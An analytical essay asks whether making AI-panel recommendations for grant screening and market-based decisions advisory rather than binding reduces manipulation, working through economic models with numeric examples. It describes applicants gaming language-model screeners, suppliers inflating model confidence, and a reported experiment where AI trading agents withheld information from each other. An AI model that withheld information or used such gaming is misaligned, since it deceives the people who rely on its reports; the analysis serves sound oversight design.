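# Does Making AI Recommendations Non-Binding Reduce the Incentive to Manipulate Them?

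## What makes a recommendation binding or advisory, and who would manipulate it?

Institutions often combine many judgments into one recommendation, called an aggregated judgment, by taking a vote among AI models, an average of several scores or a price from a market. The recommendation is binding if the institution carries it out automatically, and advisory if a person may accept, change or reject it. The person's power to reject it is a veto. Anyone with a stake in the outcome has a reason to manipulate the recommendation. A veto seems to weaken that reason, since effort spent manipulating advice is wasted if the person ignores it. The rival view is that a veto mostly shifts the effort from the process that produces the recommendation to the person who can overrule it.

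*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes an advisory system run by the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Barcelona charity that funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. Three language models, trained on the texts and review scores of earlier proposals, each sort a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. If all three choose the bottom class, the system flags the proposal for removal and two experienced reviewers look at it. If either reviewer has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes on to ordinary peer review. In the 2023 call, the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the reviewers sent 35 of those on to peer review. In the 2025 round, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the models flagged 122 of 714 and the reviewers sent on 46. The models and the rule that combines them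 are the adviser, and the two reviewers are the deciders.

### How many judgments become one

The simplest method is a vote. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), eleven large language models (LLMs) each label a text and the most frequent label wins. La Caixa requires unanimity instead, which flags fewer proposals. In a trial during the 2022 call, all three models flagged 116 of 546 proposals, a majority flagged 160, and at least one flagged 216. The threshold also determines how many models an applicant must fool. An applicant whom all three models would put in the bottom class must fool one of them under unanimity and two under majority rule.

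Averaging suits scores better than labels. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had several models score 2,267 British grant applications. They got their best results by asking one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, ten times with varied wording and averaging the answers. Those averages correlated at only 0.26 with the average scores of human reviewers. Someone who used them to pick the better of two proposals would agree with the human averages 57 to 61 per cent of the time, which is one reason for keeping a human veto. A median can resist manipulation better than a mean. If three models give 4, 5 and 6 out of ten and somebody raises the 6 to 10, the mean rises from 5 to 6.3 while the median stays at 5. An institution can also use past results to decide how much weight to give each model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found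 that weights learned this way forecast better than simple averages or any of the 15 models alone, though they presumably also show a manipulator which model is worth attacking.

All these methods rely on independent errors cancelling out, but models' errors are often correlated. The ten trading agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tended to be right and wrong together. Under the usual correction, N judges whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two. It is a fair guess that wording that fools one model will also fool most models closely related to it.

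### Four degrees of bindingness

At one end of the range, a recommendation takes effect automatically and nobody may refuse it. Only this kind is binding in the strict sense. A research agency that funds every proposal above a cut-off score works this way, though some agencies allow a small exception. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) reports that since 2017 the foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal per round, overriding the aggregate score that would otherwise decide alone.

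La Caixa's system is a default unless vetoed. Reviewers check the proposals that the models flag, and a flagged proposal is rejected unless they raise a doubt about the flag. All other proposals go straight to peer review without this check, so a favourable recommendation is effectively binding at this stage.

A recommendation may instead oblige its recipient to give reasons for not following it. Under the UK's *Financial Services Act 2012*, the Treasury can make recommendations to the Financial Policy Committee, the body at the Bank of England that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. The committee can refuse to follow one, but it must give its reasons in writing, and the Treasury must publish them and lay them before Parliament. One body can also hold both advisory and binding powers. The Bank of England describes the same committee as having broad powers to recommend and,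 over a few specified tools, powers to direct. These arrangements are between human bodies, but an institution could attach the same duty to give reasons to an AI panel's recommendations.

A recommendation is least binding when it only provides information, with no default and no duty to reply. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes AI agents that ranked research proposals using over a thousand head-to-head comparisons. Staff ran their normal process first, then showed the agents' reports to key decision makers before the shortlist was settled. The Labs found that the reports still informed decisions on marginal proposals, where a small influence can change the result.

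So the formal degree of bindingness settles who may refuse, and leaves open how much the recommendation moves the decision. That second quantity is reliance: how much a favourable rather than an unfavourable recommendation raises the chance of a favourable decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. At la Caixa one can read it off for a single step. In 2025, 46 of the 122 flagged proposals went on to peer review, and without the flag all 122 would have, so for those proposals reliance was about 0.62. (Reaching peer review is still a long way from a grant. The foundation funded 34 of the 638 proposals that got there.)

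### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists the standard terms for this gap. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over decisions, which a subordinate can have without formal authority.

In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. With probability E the superior learns what each project is worth and picks her favourite, which yields her B. Otherwise she knows nothing. If the subordinate has done his homework, which happens with probability e, he proposes his own favourite. She accepts, because a blind choice could turn out far worse and because his favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Before the cost of her own effort she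 can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The adviser controls the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the official studies the file properly and e is the probability that the adviser has an answer. If the official studies one file in ten properly and the adviser always has an answer, the adviser controls nine in ten decisions, even though the official signs all of them.

Rubber-stamping can be a rational choice in this model. The superior's gain from a little more checking is proportional to (1 − eα)B, which shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed and its interests move closer to hers. A well-informed adviser that shares her interests therefore gains real authority, and anyone who later corrupts the adviser gains that authority too. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also increase the adviser's real authority, because both leave the superior less able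 to investigate. They also consider contingent delegation, in which the superior can reverse a decision afterwards at a cost. She then overrules the subordinate only when the loss exceeds that cost, which leaves room for modest distortions.

The model is about people in firms, who care about their careers and perks. Its conclusion about control still holds if an AI panel has no interests of its own, as long as the person with the veto cannot easily find out whether the recommendation is right and somebody, such as an applicant or a supplier, has a stake in what the panel recommends.

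La Caixa's 2022 trial provides a small and ambiguous test. Two reviewers confirmed the removal of a flagged proposal that the ordinary process, run in parallel, later funded. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suspect that the reviewers had an incentive to agree with the algorithm, because agreeing spared them from justifying a decision of their own. But reviewers also rejected one of the 13 proposals in the pile that no model had flagged, and that proposal was later funded too. Misjudgment fits both cases about as well as deference does.

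### Three manipulators and two routes

The people the system judges have the most obvious motive to manipulate it. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports a blind comparison of 32 one-page proposals for eight projects, some written by humans and some by AI. The AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals roughly a point higher, and the human reviewers showed no such bias. Eight projects is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, an applicant can gain a point by having a model write the proposal, without improving the idea.

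Participants in the aggregation can cheat as well. When independent companies supply the models and the combining rule gives more weight to confident answers, a supplier may exaggerate its model's confidence to gain influence or reward, as Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) point out in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. They propose having each model wager on its forecast and using the wagers as weights, so that unfounded confidence costs money. Participants can also mislead one another. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) let AI traders post public messages. The agents on average held back information in 99 per cent of the markets, although the messages made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the price.

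The last potential manipulator is the adviser itself, or its owner. Thelwall and colleagues warn that the political priorities of a commercial model's makers could influence which research on sensitive topics gets funded. An owner can shift every score by an amount too small to notice easily in any single case, while an applicant can usually influence only one.

Each of these manipulators can either distort the recommendation or persuade the decider. A manipulator who distorts the recommendation changes the adviser's inputs, votes or prices so that it recommends what the manipulator wants. One who persuades the decider tries directly to change the beliefs or motives of the person with the veto, whatever the recommendation is. For example, an applicant to la Caixa might distort the recommendation by imitating the phrasing of past winners to get round the models, or try to persuade a reviewer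 by lobbying them or planting a false claim where a hurried reader will find it. Deciders also want explanations, which give the owner of an advisory system a ready-made way to persuade them. La Caixa's system produces charts of a proposal's strong and weak sections for the reviewers, and Stanford's agents write out why one proposal beat another.

When a recommendation is fully binding, a manipulator has no one to persuade except whoever can change the rule. Giving someone a veto makes distorting the recommendation less valuable, but it also creates a person worth persuading. Which effect is larger depends on how much that person relies on the recommendation, and on how hard or expensive it is to distort the recommendation or to persuade them.

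A grant applicant manipulates a score by raising it without improving the quality that the funder wants to measure. Repairing a weak method also raises the score, but it does so by improving that quality, so it is honest. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* quotes the researcher Geraint Rees as saying that once every applicant has AI polish, "the quality floor rises, but the ceiling stays the same". Some of that polish hides weak ideas, but some removes a handicap, because reviewers tend to mark down clumsy English whatever the merit of the science. Attempts to persuade the person making the final decision can also be honest or manipulative. A veto exists partly so that she can act on true and relevant reasons that she can check, whereas deceit, pressure and bribes get a decision that the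 reasons would not support.

### Prediction markets and decision markets

A prediction market combines traders' judgments through trade. In the common design, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) sets out, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 60 cents serves as a forecast of 60 per cent. A trader who believes the true chance is 70 per cent expects to earn 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price towards her belief. The other side of the trade is often an automatic market maker. The one in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* sets prices with the function C = b log(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b)), where q₁ and q₂ count the shares sold on each outcome and b determines how hard the price is to move. With b at 100, as in that experiment,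 pushing a price from 50 to 80 cents costs about $92 and buys about 139 shares. If the true chance is 50 per cent, those shares pay back $69 on average, so the distortion costs about $22, provided nobody trades against it. The market's main defence is that other traders can profit by trading against the distortion, but how well this works depends on how accurately they judge the true chance. In Galanis's experiment, the typical market of AI agents priced the right answer at almost 1 when the puzzle was easy but at only 0.5 when it was hardest.

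A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each option, whose prices help people choose between the options. Suppose a foundation can fund either a malaria or a tuberculosis programme. It opens a market on each, with contracts that pay $1 if the programme goes ahead and meets its target within five years. Malaria trades at 55 cents and tuberculosis at 40. If the market is binding, the foundation must fund the malaria programme; if it is advisory, an official sees both prices and may still choose tuberculosis. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed both advisory markets that inform legislators and a binding system he calls futarchy, in which a policy becomes law when market estimates of national welfare are clearly higher with it than without it. Whether the market is binding or advisory, the organiser cancels all trades on the rejected option and returns the stakes, because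 nobody will learn how that option would have turned out, so traders win or lose money only on the chosen option.

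## How much does a veto reduce what manipulation pays?

Consider an applicant who would gain B from approval. The adviser recommends approval with probability p. The decider approves a share a₁ of the cases that come with a favourable recommendation and a smaller share a₀ of the others, so the applicant's chance is a₀ + p(a₁ − a₀). The difference a₁ − a₀ is reliance, r. If distorting the recommendation raises p by q and costs c, its expected profit is

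B × q × r − c.

For illustration, suppose B is €100,000, q is 0.4 and c is €10,000. If the recommendation is binding (r = 1), the applicant earns €30,000 from distortion. If the decider nearly always follows it (r = 0.9), the applicant earns €26,000. The gain falls to €2,000 at r = 0.3, and the applicant breaks even at r = 0.25.

A rarely used veto therefore costs this manipulator €4,000 out of €30,000. The break-even reliance is c/(Bq), which falls as the prize grows or the cost of distortion shrinks. If the prize is ten times larger, or the cost ten times smaller, it drops from 0.25 to 0.025. An official sceptical enough to make gaming a small grant pointless may therefore still leave a large contract well worth gaming.

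The veto also lets the applicant profit from persuading the decider, which was not possible when the recommendation was binding. If persuasion raises the chance of approval by s and costs k, it earns B × s − k, or €17,000 with s = 0.25 and k = €8,000. At r = 0.3 distortion earns only €2,000, so the applicant will switch to persuasion. The veto therefore cuts the best available profit from €30,000 to €17,000, a much smaller reduction than the fall to €2,000 calculated from distortion alone. With these numbers, the applicant switches from distortion to persuasion once reliance falls below 0.675.

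An applicant may also use both distortion and persuasion. The two effects will rarely add up in full, because someone who already has a favourable recommendation has less to gain from persuasion. But at r = 0.9, distortion alone earns €26,000. If persuasion adds just 12 percentage points to the chance of approval, the total passes the €30,000 that a binding recommendation offered, and the veto has made manipulation more profitable.

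Reliance and persuasion are also connected, because the reason r is low affects s. A decider who relies little on the recommendation because she has checked the facts herself is probably hard to persuade of something false. But if she relies little on it because she prefers to listen to whoever calls her, she is easy to persuade, so s is high even though r is low.

### A veto needs its own evidence

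Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, model a decider who must accept or reject a project, which may be good or bad, on the advice of a biased expert. The expert gains more than the decider does when a good project goes ahead. He sees a noisy signal between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good projects, and he recommends acceptance whenever the signal exceeds a threshold he chooses in his own interest.

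Their formulas imply that a decider who knows only what the adviser recommends may follow him even when he is strongly biased. Suppose 40 per cent of projects are good, a good one gains her 1 and a bad one loses her 1. If she could see the signal, she would accept any project with a signal above 0.6. An adviser who values good projects six times as highly as she does recommends any project with a signal above 0.2. Under the simplest signal structure in the paper, a bad project exceeds her threshold 16 per cent of the time and his 64 per cent of the time. She still follows his advice, because half of the projects he recommends are good and she can't tell which ones, so accepting them all is no worse for her than rejecting them all. If his bias were any larger, she would reject everything.

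Her reliance is therefore 1 or 0. If the advice has any value to her, the outcome is the same as if she had handed over the decision. The same is true when an outsider corrupts an honest adviser without her knowledge. She passes on the distortion in full, and r stays at 1 even if she has complete legal freedom to refuse.

In the next case, she also has her own signal, which is as accurate as the adviser's and has independent errors. Half of all projects are good and the adviser is honest. She accepts when her signal is above 0.75, rejects when it is below 0.25, and follows the recommendation in between. Her signal falls in that middle range half the time, so a manipulated recommendation can change her decision only half the time. Reliance is therefore 0.5, and the manipulator's profit from distortion falls from €30,000 to €10,000. If the project is bad, she rejects it 44 per cent of the time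 whatever the adviser recommends.

The reviewer's evidence has to be more independent than it may seem. If she reads only the adviser's summary, she has no second signal. If she reads the same doctored application, she has a second signal, but its errors are correlated with the adviser's, and whatever fooled the models may well fool her too. If she telephones a former collaborator or looks at the raw data, she is using evidence the applicant did not write. This reasoning applies fairly directly to AI panels because it depends only on where her information comes from.

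A second check can also make the first checker less strict. Garfagnini and colleagues compare advice with a rule under which both parties must vote yes. An unbiased expert who would require a signal of at least 0.5 if he were deciding alone votes yes at 0.33 under that rule, because his yes counts only when the decider has also seen something encouraging. The decider does better when she can override the expert's advice in either direction than when she can only block. A language model panel's standards won't fall on their own, but the people who set its threshold might lower it if they expect a human to catch the mistakes.

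### The price of relying less

Low reliance also reduces the incentive for honest work. Suppose the applicant could repair a weak method for €15,000 and raise the chance of a favourable recommendation by the same 0.4. With a binding recommendation, the repair earns €25,000. At r = 0.3 it loses €3,000, while faking still earns €2,000. Since faking is usually cheaper, a decider who merely gives recommendations little weight may discourage honest work before she discourages faking. Independent evidence reduces this problem, because she may notice the repaired method without relying on the recommendation.

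Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight a decider should give to data that people can manipulate. Each applicant has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ. The decider sees only a score x and makes an award of β times x plus a constant, where β is the weight she puts on the score. Applicants inflate their scores until a little more inflation would cost more than it brings in, which gives

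x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. Inflation is proportional to the weight. In the version where the cost of inflation rises with its square, halving the weight halves the inflation and cuts the manipulator's profit to a quarter. Here lower reliance deters smoothly, unlike in the first model, where the applicant either distorts or does not.

In their numerical example, m and both variances equal 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated. The decider's average squared error, once she has set the constant well, is then

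(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is what she loses by ignoring good information, and the second is the noise that gaming adds. The error is 1 whether she ignores the score or takes it at face value, with a weight of 1. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is never zero, though it approaches zero as manipulation becomes easier.

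A decider would find it hard to stick to a weight of 0.59. Applicants inflate only moderately at that weight, so their scores are fairly reliable, and once she sees them she would do better to use a weight of 0.74. If applicants foresee that she will raise the weight, they inflate more. The process settles at 0.68, where her weight is the best one for the scores it produces and the error is 0.32.

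A person with a free veto is in this position. She may announce that she will discount the panel's scores, but once she sees them she has good reason to give them more weight than she promised. Only a commitment keeps the weight at 0.59, and one way to commit is to use a formula that nobody may override. On this account, the best protection against gaming is a binding rule that gives the manipulable score a low weight, because if the score is only advisory she will still give it a weight of 0.68. Commitment removes about 9 per cent of the error in this example, but the gain can be far larger when the applicants who are best at gaming are also the weakest.

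In *Accept or Reject?*, the decider similarly gains by committing in advance to ignore some of her own information, because the adviser then sets a higher bar for recommending acceptance.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming makes the score less informative because some people game more than others. If everybody inflated their score by the same amount, the decider could subtract it. Writing assistance from a language model should therefore harm a panel's scores most while some applicants use it and others don't. According to the paper, the prescription can reverse if the decider values the gaming ability itself, as a college might value a talent for preparing for tests, or if she wants to encourage the effort that raises scores. Another limit is that the award in the model is a linear function of the score, while many AI panels vote and apply a cut-off. A cut-off concentrates the incentive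 to game on applicants near it.

### Does discretion make reports more honest?

In the models so far, whoever inflates a score has to give something up to do it. But much of what reaches a decider is talk, which the speaker can falsify without giving anything up. Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave the standard account in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows a fact that matters to both sides and sends a message. The receiver, who hasn't committed to any response, then chooses an action that affects them both. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the sender can reveal everything when the two want exactly the same thing, and that nothing useful gets through when one side's gain is the other's loss. Crawford and Sobel studied the cases in between.

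In their main example, the right action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to match it, and the sender wants an action that is higher by a fixed bias, say 0.1. The receiver can't trust an exact report, because the sender would add 0.1 if she believed it and 0.2 if she subtracted 0.1 to correct for that. The sender can credibly report only which interval the right action lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there are at most two intervals, below 0.3 and above it, and the receiver responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right action is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so he is indifferent. Below 0.3 he prefers the lower response and above it the higher one, so he has no reason to lie about the interval.

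This sender can't communicate anything precise because the receiver is free to discount what he tells her, so her discretion has not made him candid. Crawford and Sobel show that information improves as the two sides' preferences get closer, but a power to refuse does not bring those preferences closer.

It may then be better to let the sender decide. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a principal prefers delegating the decision over listening to advice and deciding herself, as long as the conflict of interest is small relative to her uncertainty. In the example, this is because a sender with full control always overshoots by 0.1, which is a smaller error than she makes by guessing within a wide interval. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme.

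*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) qualifies the second finding, because the effect of a veto depends on what happens after the decider uses it. Dessein finds for this example that, with the status quo fixed at a level p₀, full delegation beats a veto whenever the adviser's bias is at most (1 − p₀)/3. If the status quo is 0.4, the limit is 0.2, so the decider should delegate fully to an adviser with a bias of 0.1. But if she can choose the fallback herself, a veto can do at least as well as any other arrangement in a wide class. In the example, she should set the fallback at 1 minus the bias, or 0.9. The adviser then proposes what he wants up to 0.9 and never proposes anything higher.

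| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Decide without asking | 0.083 |
| Listen, then decide freely | 0.031 |
| Let the adviser decide | 0.010 |
| Let the adviser propose, with a veto that leads to 0.9 | 0.009 |

The override rate alone doesn't show whether a veto deters the adviser. In the last arrangement, the decider approves every proposal she receives, so her override rate is zero, but her veto still stops the adviser from proposing anything above 0.9. The uninformed decider in *Accept or Reject?* also has an override rate of zero, but her veto has no effect.

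Mylovanov also shows that giving the decider more freedom would make things worse. If she could replace a rejected proposal with anything she liked, she would keep correcting for the adviser's bias, and his proposals would become vague again. Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007) is more favourable to vetoes because it allows for bad projects. In its model, a veto beats delegation at any workable level of conflict if bad projects are common enough and the veto makes the agent drop those he would otherwise carry out. Of these models, Marino's is probably the closest to a funder that screens applications.

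Most AI panels that screen proposals inform accept-or-reject decisions, so Dessein's case for handing over control applies to them less directly than it does to choices along a scale, such as setting a budget. In *Accept or Reject?*, listening to advice and delegating the decision give the same result when the decider is uninformed, and listening is better when she has evidence of her own. An applicant who writes to the decider is a Crawford–Sobel sender, and so is a supplier who has tuned the panel to favour its own products, but a panel of models with no stake in the outcome is not.

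### A rule that binds half the time

Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, makes the most direct argument that human discretion can make people report honestly to an automated system. In the model, a decider publishes a rule that assigns an action to each message. The rule applies with probability χ. Otherwise, a human reads the message, infers what it reveals and does what she thinks best. Iakovlev mainly interprets this as an algorithm deciding a share χ of cases while people decide the rest. This differs from a veto over every recommendation because the human decides her cases in place of the rule and does not review its output.

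His illustration has two types of applicant, strong and weak, and two messages, "strong" and "weak". The action is a number between 0 and 1, which we can think of as the share of the requested money that the applicant gets. Every applicant, strong or weak, wants as much as possible. With probability one half, the rule applies and sets the action to 1 for "strong" and 0 for "weak". When the human decides, she chooses 1 if she is certain that the applicant is strong, 0 if she is certain that he is weak, and something in between if she is unsure.

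Suppose that applicants use both messages. Strong and weak applicants want the same thing, so the two messages must give them the same payoff, or they would all send the better one. The rule gives "strong" 1 more than "weak", so the human must give "weak" 1 more than "strong". She does that only if she is certain that applicants who send "weak" are strong and those who send "strong" are weak. This requires every strong applicant to send "weak" and every weak one to send "strong". Each applicant then gets 1 from either the rule or the human and 0 from the other, which averages to one half. This is the only equilibrium in which applicants use both messages, and in it the human can tell exactly which applicants are strong.

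The balance is easily upset. If the rule applied in only 40 per cent of cases, "weak" would yield 0.6 and "strong" 0.4, so everybody would switch to "weak". To restore the balance, the human would have to react less sharply, which she does only if the messages are less informative.

Full revelation also leads to large errors in this example, because the rule pays the wrong people whenever it applies. Suppose half the applicants are strong and the decider wants to minimise squared error. The human makes no errors and the rule is always wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 0.5. Paying every applicant one half without asking any questions would reduce it to 0.25.

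To fix this, Iakovlev proposes applying the rule more often and making its payments differ less between the two messages. The messages are equally attractive when the gap between the payments is (1 − χ)/χ, which is 1 when χ is 0.5, about 0.11 when χ is 0.9 and about 0.01 when χ is 0.99. As the human's share shrinks, the perverse gap almost disappears, but the answers remain just as informative.

### Why full automation fails in the worst case

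Removing the human completely also removes the discipline that a veto provides, as Iakovlev's audit example helps to show. An auditor gives a bank a score between 0 and 1 and wants high scores to go only to sound banks. A score of a is worth √a to the bank, so the bank dislikes risk. The bank has a 40 per cent chance of being sound. Under the best fully automatic rule, a bank that claims to be sound gets a score of 1 with probability one third and 0 otherwise, while a bank that admits to being unsound always gets one ninth. Both answers are worth one third to the bank, so it gains nothing by lying. If it tells the truth, the auditor's payoff rises to 0.67, from 0.60 without any communication.

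But the bank does equally well by lying. If it always claims to be sound, the auditor's payoff falls to 0.53, and if it always claims to be unsound, to 0.58. Either way the auditor would have done better not to ask. Any fully automatic rule that gets truthful answers from someone who only wants a higher score has to make every answer equally good for him, so he can just as well give meaningless ones. A decider who plans for the worst case therefore can't count on gaining anything from such a rule.

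A small chance of meeting a thinking human removes applicants' indifference between the two messages. With a suitable rule, the messages remain equally attractive only if they carry real information. Iakovlev therefore concludes that full automation is never the best choice in the worst case, though the automated share can be as close to 1 as the decider likes. He proves that with only two types of applicant, and under a uniqueness condition, the decider can guarantee herself as much as the best fully automatic rule would give her if applicants answered truthfully. With more types, she can guarantee herself less. In an insurance example with three types, her payoff is 0.21 with no communication, a guaranteed 0.23 with the suitable rule, and 0.27 with the best automatic rule and truthful answers.

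The gains in these examples come from lotteries, which let the decider treat two people differently while keeping both indifferent. In the squared-error version of the strong-and-weak example, lotteries only add error, and the applicant doesn't mind risk. By Iakovlev's formula, the best attainable payoff is then no higher than the payoff from not asking, whatever share of cases the human handles.

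A more serious difficulty is that the "worst case" leaves out the possibility that all applicants say "strong". In the half-and-half example, the rule then gives them 1 and the human, who has learned nothing, gives them 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Switching to "weak" would bring at most 0.5, so nobody switches, and every applicant is better off than in the revealing equilibrium. Iakovlev acknowledges that no mechanism of this kind eliminates such pooling. He excludes it by assumption and cites experiments by Cai and Wang that suggest people are averse to it. Excluding it is a big assumption for a grant competition, where almost every applicant claims to be excellent.

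The result also requires the rule and the human to reward opposite messages. If both reward the same message, everyone sends it. Most human oversight of AI panels has this problem, since the reviewer and the models are both meant to pick strong proposals. So the theorem shows that some discretion can discourage misreporting to an algorithm, but it gives little reason to expect this from an ordinary reviewer who can overrule a score.

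### Costless talk, indifferent applicants and careful humans

Lying usually has some cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and evidence that people can withhold but not falsify at the other. Even a small cost of lying rules out the upside-down equilibrium. Everyone in it lies, so strong applicants would have to earn more by saying "weak" and weak applicants would have to earn more by saying "strong", which can't both be true. The designer could fix this by reversing the rule so that it pays people who call themselves weak. Telling the truth would then be an equilibrium, and the cost of lying would help sustain it, but a funder seems unlikely to adopt such a rule.

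Small costs matter less in models of plain cheap talk. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, lets the sender combine free messages with ones that are costly to falsify, and finds that the model comes arbitrarily close to Crawford and Sobel's as those costs shrink. Crawford and Sobel's results therefore apply fairly well to cover letters and summaries, which a language model can now produce for almost nothing, but less well to laboratory records or audited accounts.

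Iakovlev's argument depends even more heavily on the assumption that the applicant wants the same thing whatever the facts. That is reasonable for someone who will take the money in any case, but less so for someone who would suffer if a bad project went ahead, like the adviser in *Accept or Reject?*, who shares the loss. Once preferences depend on the facts, the two messages no longer have to be equally good for every applicant, and the step that forced full revelation fails. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) examines how well communication holds up when preferences depend only slightly on the facts. None of these senders is paid for accuracy, unlike a forecaster in a market.

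All these models also assume that the human draws the correct inference from every message. In Iakovlev's example, she has to understand that "strong" means weak. If one human in ten instead took messages at face value, human decisions could favour "weak" by at most 0.8 on average. This would no longer offset the rule's advantage of 1 for "strong", so every applicant would say "strong". A designer who knew the share of credulous humans could reduce the rule's advantage to match. If half the humans were credulous, their decisions would cancel out those of the sceptics, leaving nothing to offset any advantage the rule gave to "strong".

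A trusting decider is also easier to persuade directly, which changes the payoffs in the model. If the same €8,000 of persuasion raised the chance of approval by 0.5 instead of 0.25, it would earn €42,000, more than the return from distorting a binding recommendation.

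## Do forecasters stay honest when a market advises instead of deciding?

An applicant can exaggerate in a cover letter for free, but a trader in a prediction market loses money by being wrong. Markets reward accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to how close the forecast came to what happened. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of p loses (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not. In a market, each trader collects the difference between her own score and the score of the price she replaced. On average she gains

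(truth − old price)² − (truth − new price)²,

where "truth" is the chance she actually believes in. She does best by moving the price all the way to the truth, which makes the second term zero. Economists call a rule strictly proper if, as here, only the honest forecast earns the most.

A decision market, however, scores only the forecast for the chosen option, and its own prices influence the choice.

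### How a neutral forecaster gains by lying

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that a forecaster can profit from misreporting even if she doesn't care which option wins. Suppose option A trades at 0.8 and option B at 0.2, but she knows that their true chances of success are 0.9 and 0.7. She trades last, and the institution must take the option with the higher price.

If she corrects both prices, the institution takes A and she earns (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01. Her correction to B earns nothing, because the organiser cancels all bets on B. So she corrects B to 0.7 but marks A down to 0.69. The institution then takes B, and she earns (0.7 − 0.2)², or 0.25, which is 25 times as much. The institution gets an option with a 70 per cent chance of success instead of one with a 90 per cent chance.

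*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an expert lies about a price that was already right. A company will invest in solar or wind power. The market puts solar's chance of a profit at 2/3, but the expert knows that it is 1/3. Wind trades at its true chance, 2/5. If she reports both chances truthfully, the company builds wind turbines and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the wind price. If she tells the truth about solar but reports that wind has no chance, the company builds solar and pays her for correcting the solar price. In both examples she steers the decision towards the option whose price she can improve most.

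Chen and colleagues recount that Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honesty strictly best for an expert if the decision follows mechanically from the forecast. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) still cite this result as a reason that using forecasting markets to make real decisions looks hard.

The liar needs to trade last or to know something nobody else knows. Once A stands at 0.69, another trader who knows the truth can earn (0.9 − 0.69)², about 0.044, by moving it back to 0.9. That restores A to the lead and leaves the liar with a loss. When the models on an AI panel all report at once, none of them can correct another's report afterwards.

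### What happens if the decider may refuse

If the market is only advisory, the decider might take the favoured option with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, for reasons unrelated to their merits. An honest forecaster then earns an average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.082. A liar who makes B the favoured option earns 0.25 if the decider takes B and loses about 0.034 if the decider takes A, because she moved A's price away from the truth. On average she earns 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.034, or about 0.165.

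| Chance that the decider takes the favoured option | Reliance | Honest forecast earns | Lie earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the market decides) | 1 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.082 | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.108 |

Honesty and lying do equally well when the decider takes the option the market favours about 54 per cent of the time. Reliance is then only 0.08, because being favoured raises an option's chance of being chosen from 46 to 54 per cent. A veto reduces the gain from lying, but in this example honesty is the better strategy only if the decider almost ignores the market.

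The forecaster can also set both prices close to 0.8, with B just ahead, which distorts each price by only 0.1. This smaller lie remains profitable at even lower reliance, as long as the decider follows the market more than about 52 per cent of the time. If the two options are almost equally good, the forecaster can reverse their order with a tiny distortion, so lying can be profitable at nearly any reliance above zero, but choosing the wrong option then does little harm.

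Software can have the same incentive if it is rewarded for its score. A language model that gives an opinion and gets no feedback on the result has no such reward. But a funder might give more weight to models with good records, as a panel with learned weights could, and it sees results only for the projects it funds. A supplier can then gain influence by steering money towards projects on which its model has better information than the others.

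### Give every option a chance

Chen and colleagues found a complete remedy for a forecaster who cares only about her expected score on the forecast she is making. The decider must give every option some chance of being chosen, however small, and divide the score by that chance. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the honest forecaster then expects

0.7 × (0.01 / 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.25 / 0.3) = 0.26.

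The probabilities cancel out, so a forecaster expects to earn as much as she would from two separate prediction markets. If she lies, she expects 0.25 − 0.034, or about 0.216, and can't increase that by influencing the choice. Honest reporting has the higher expected payoff at any split, including 99 to 1.

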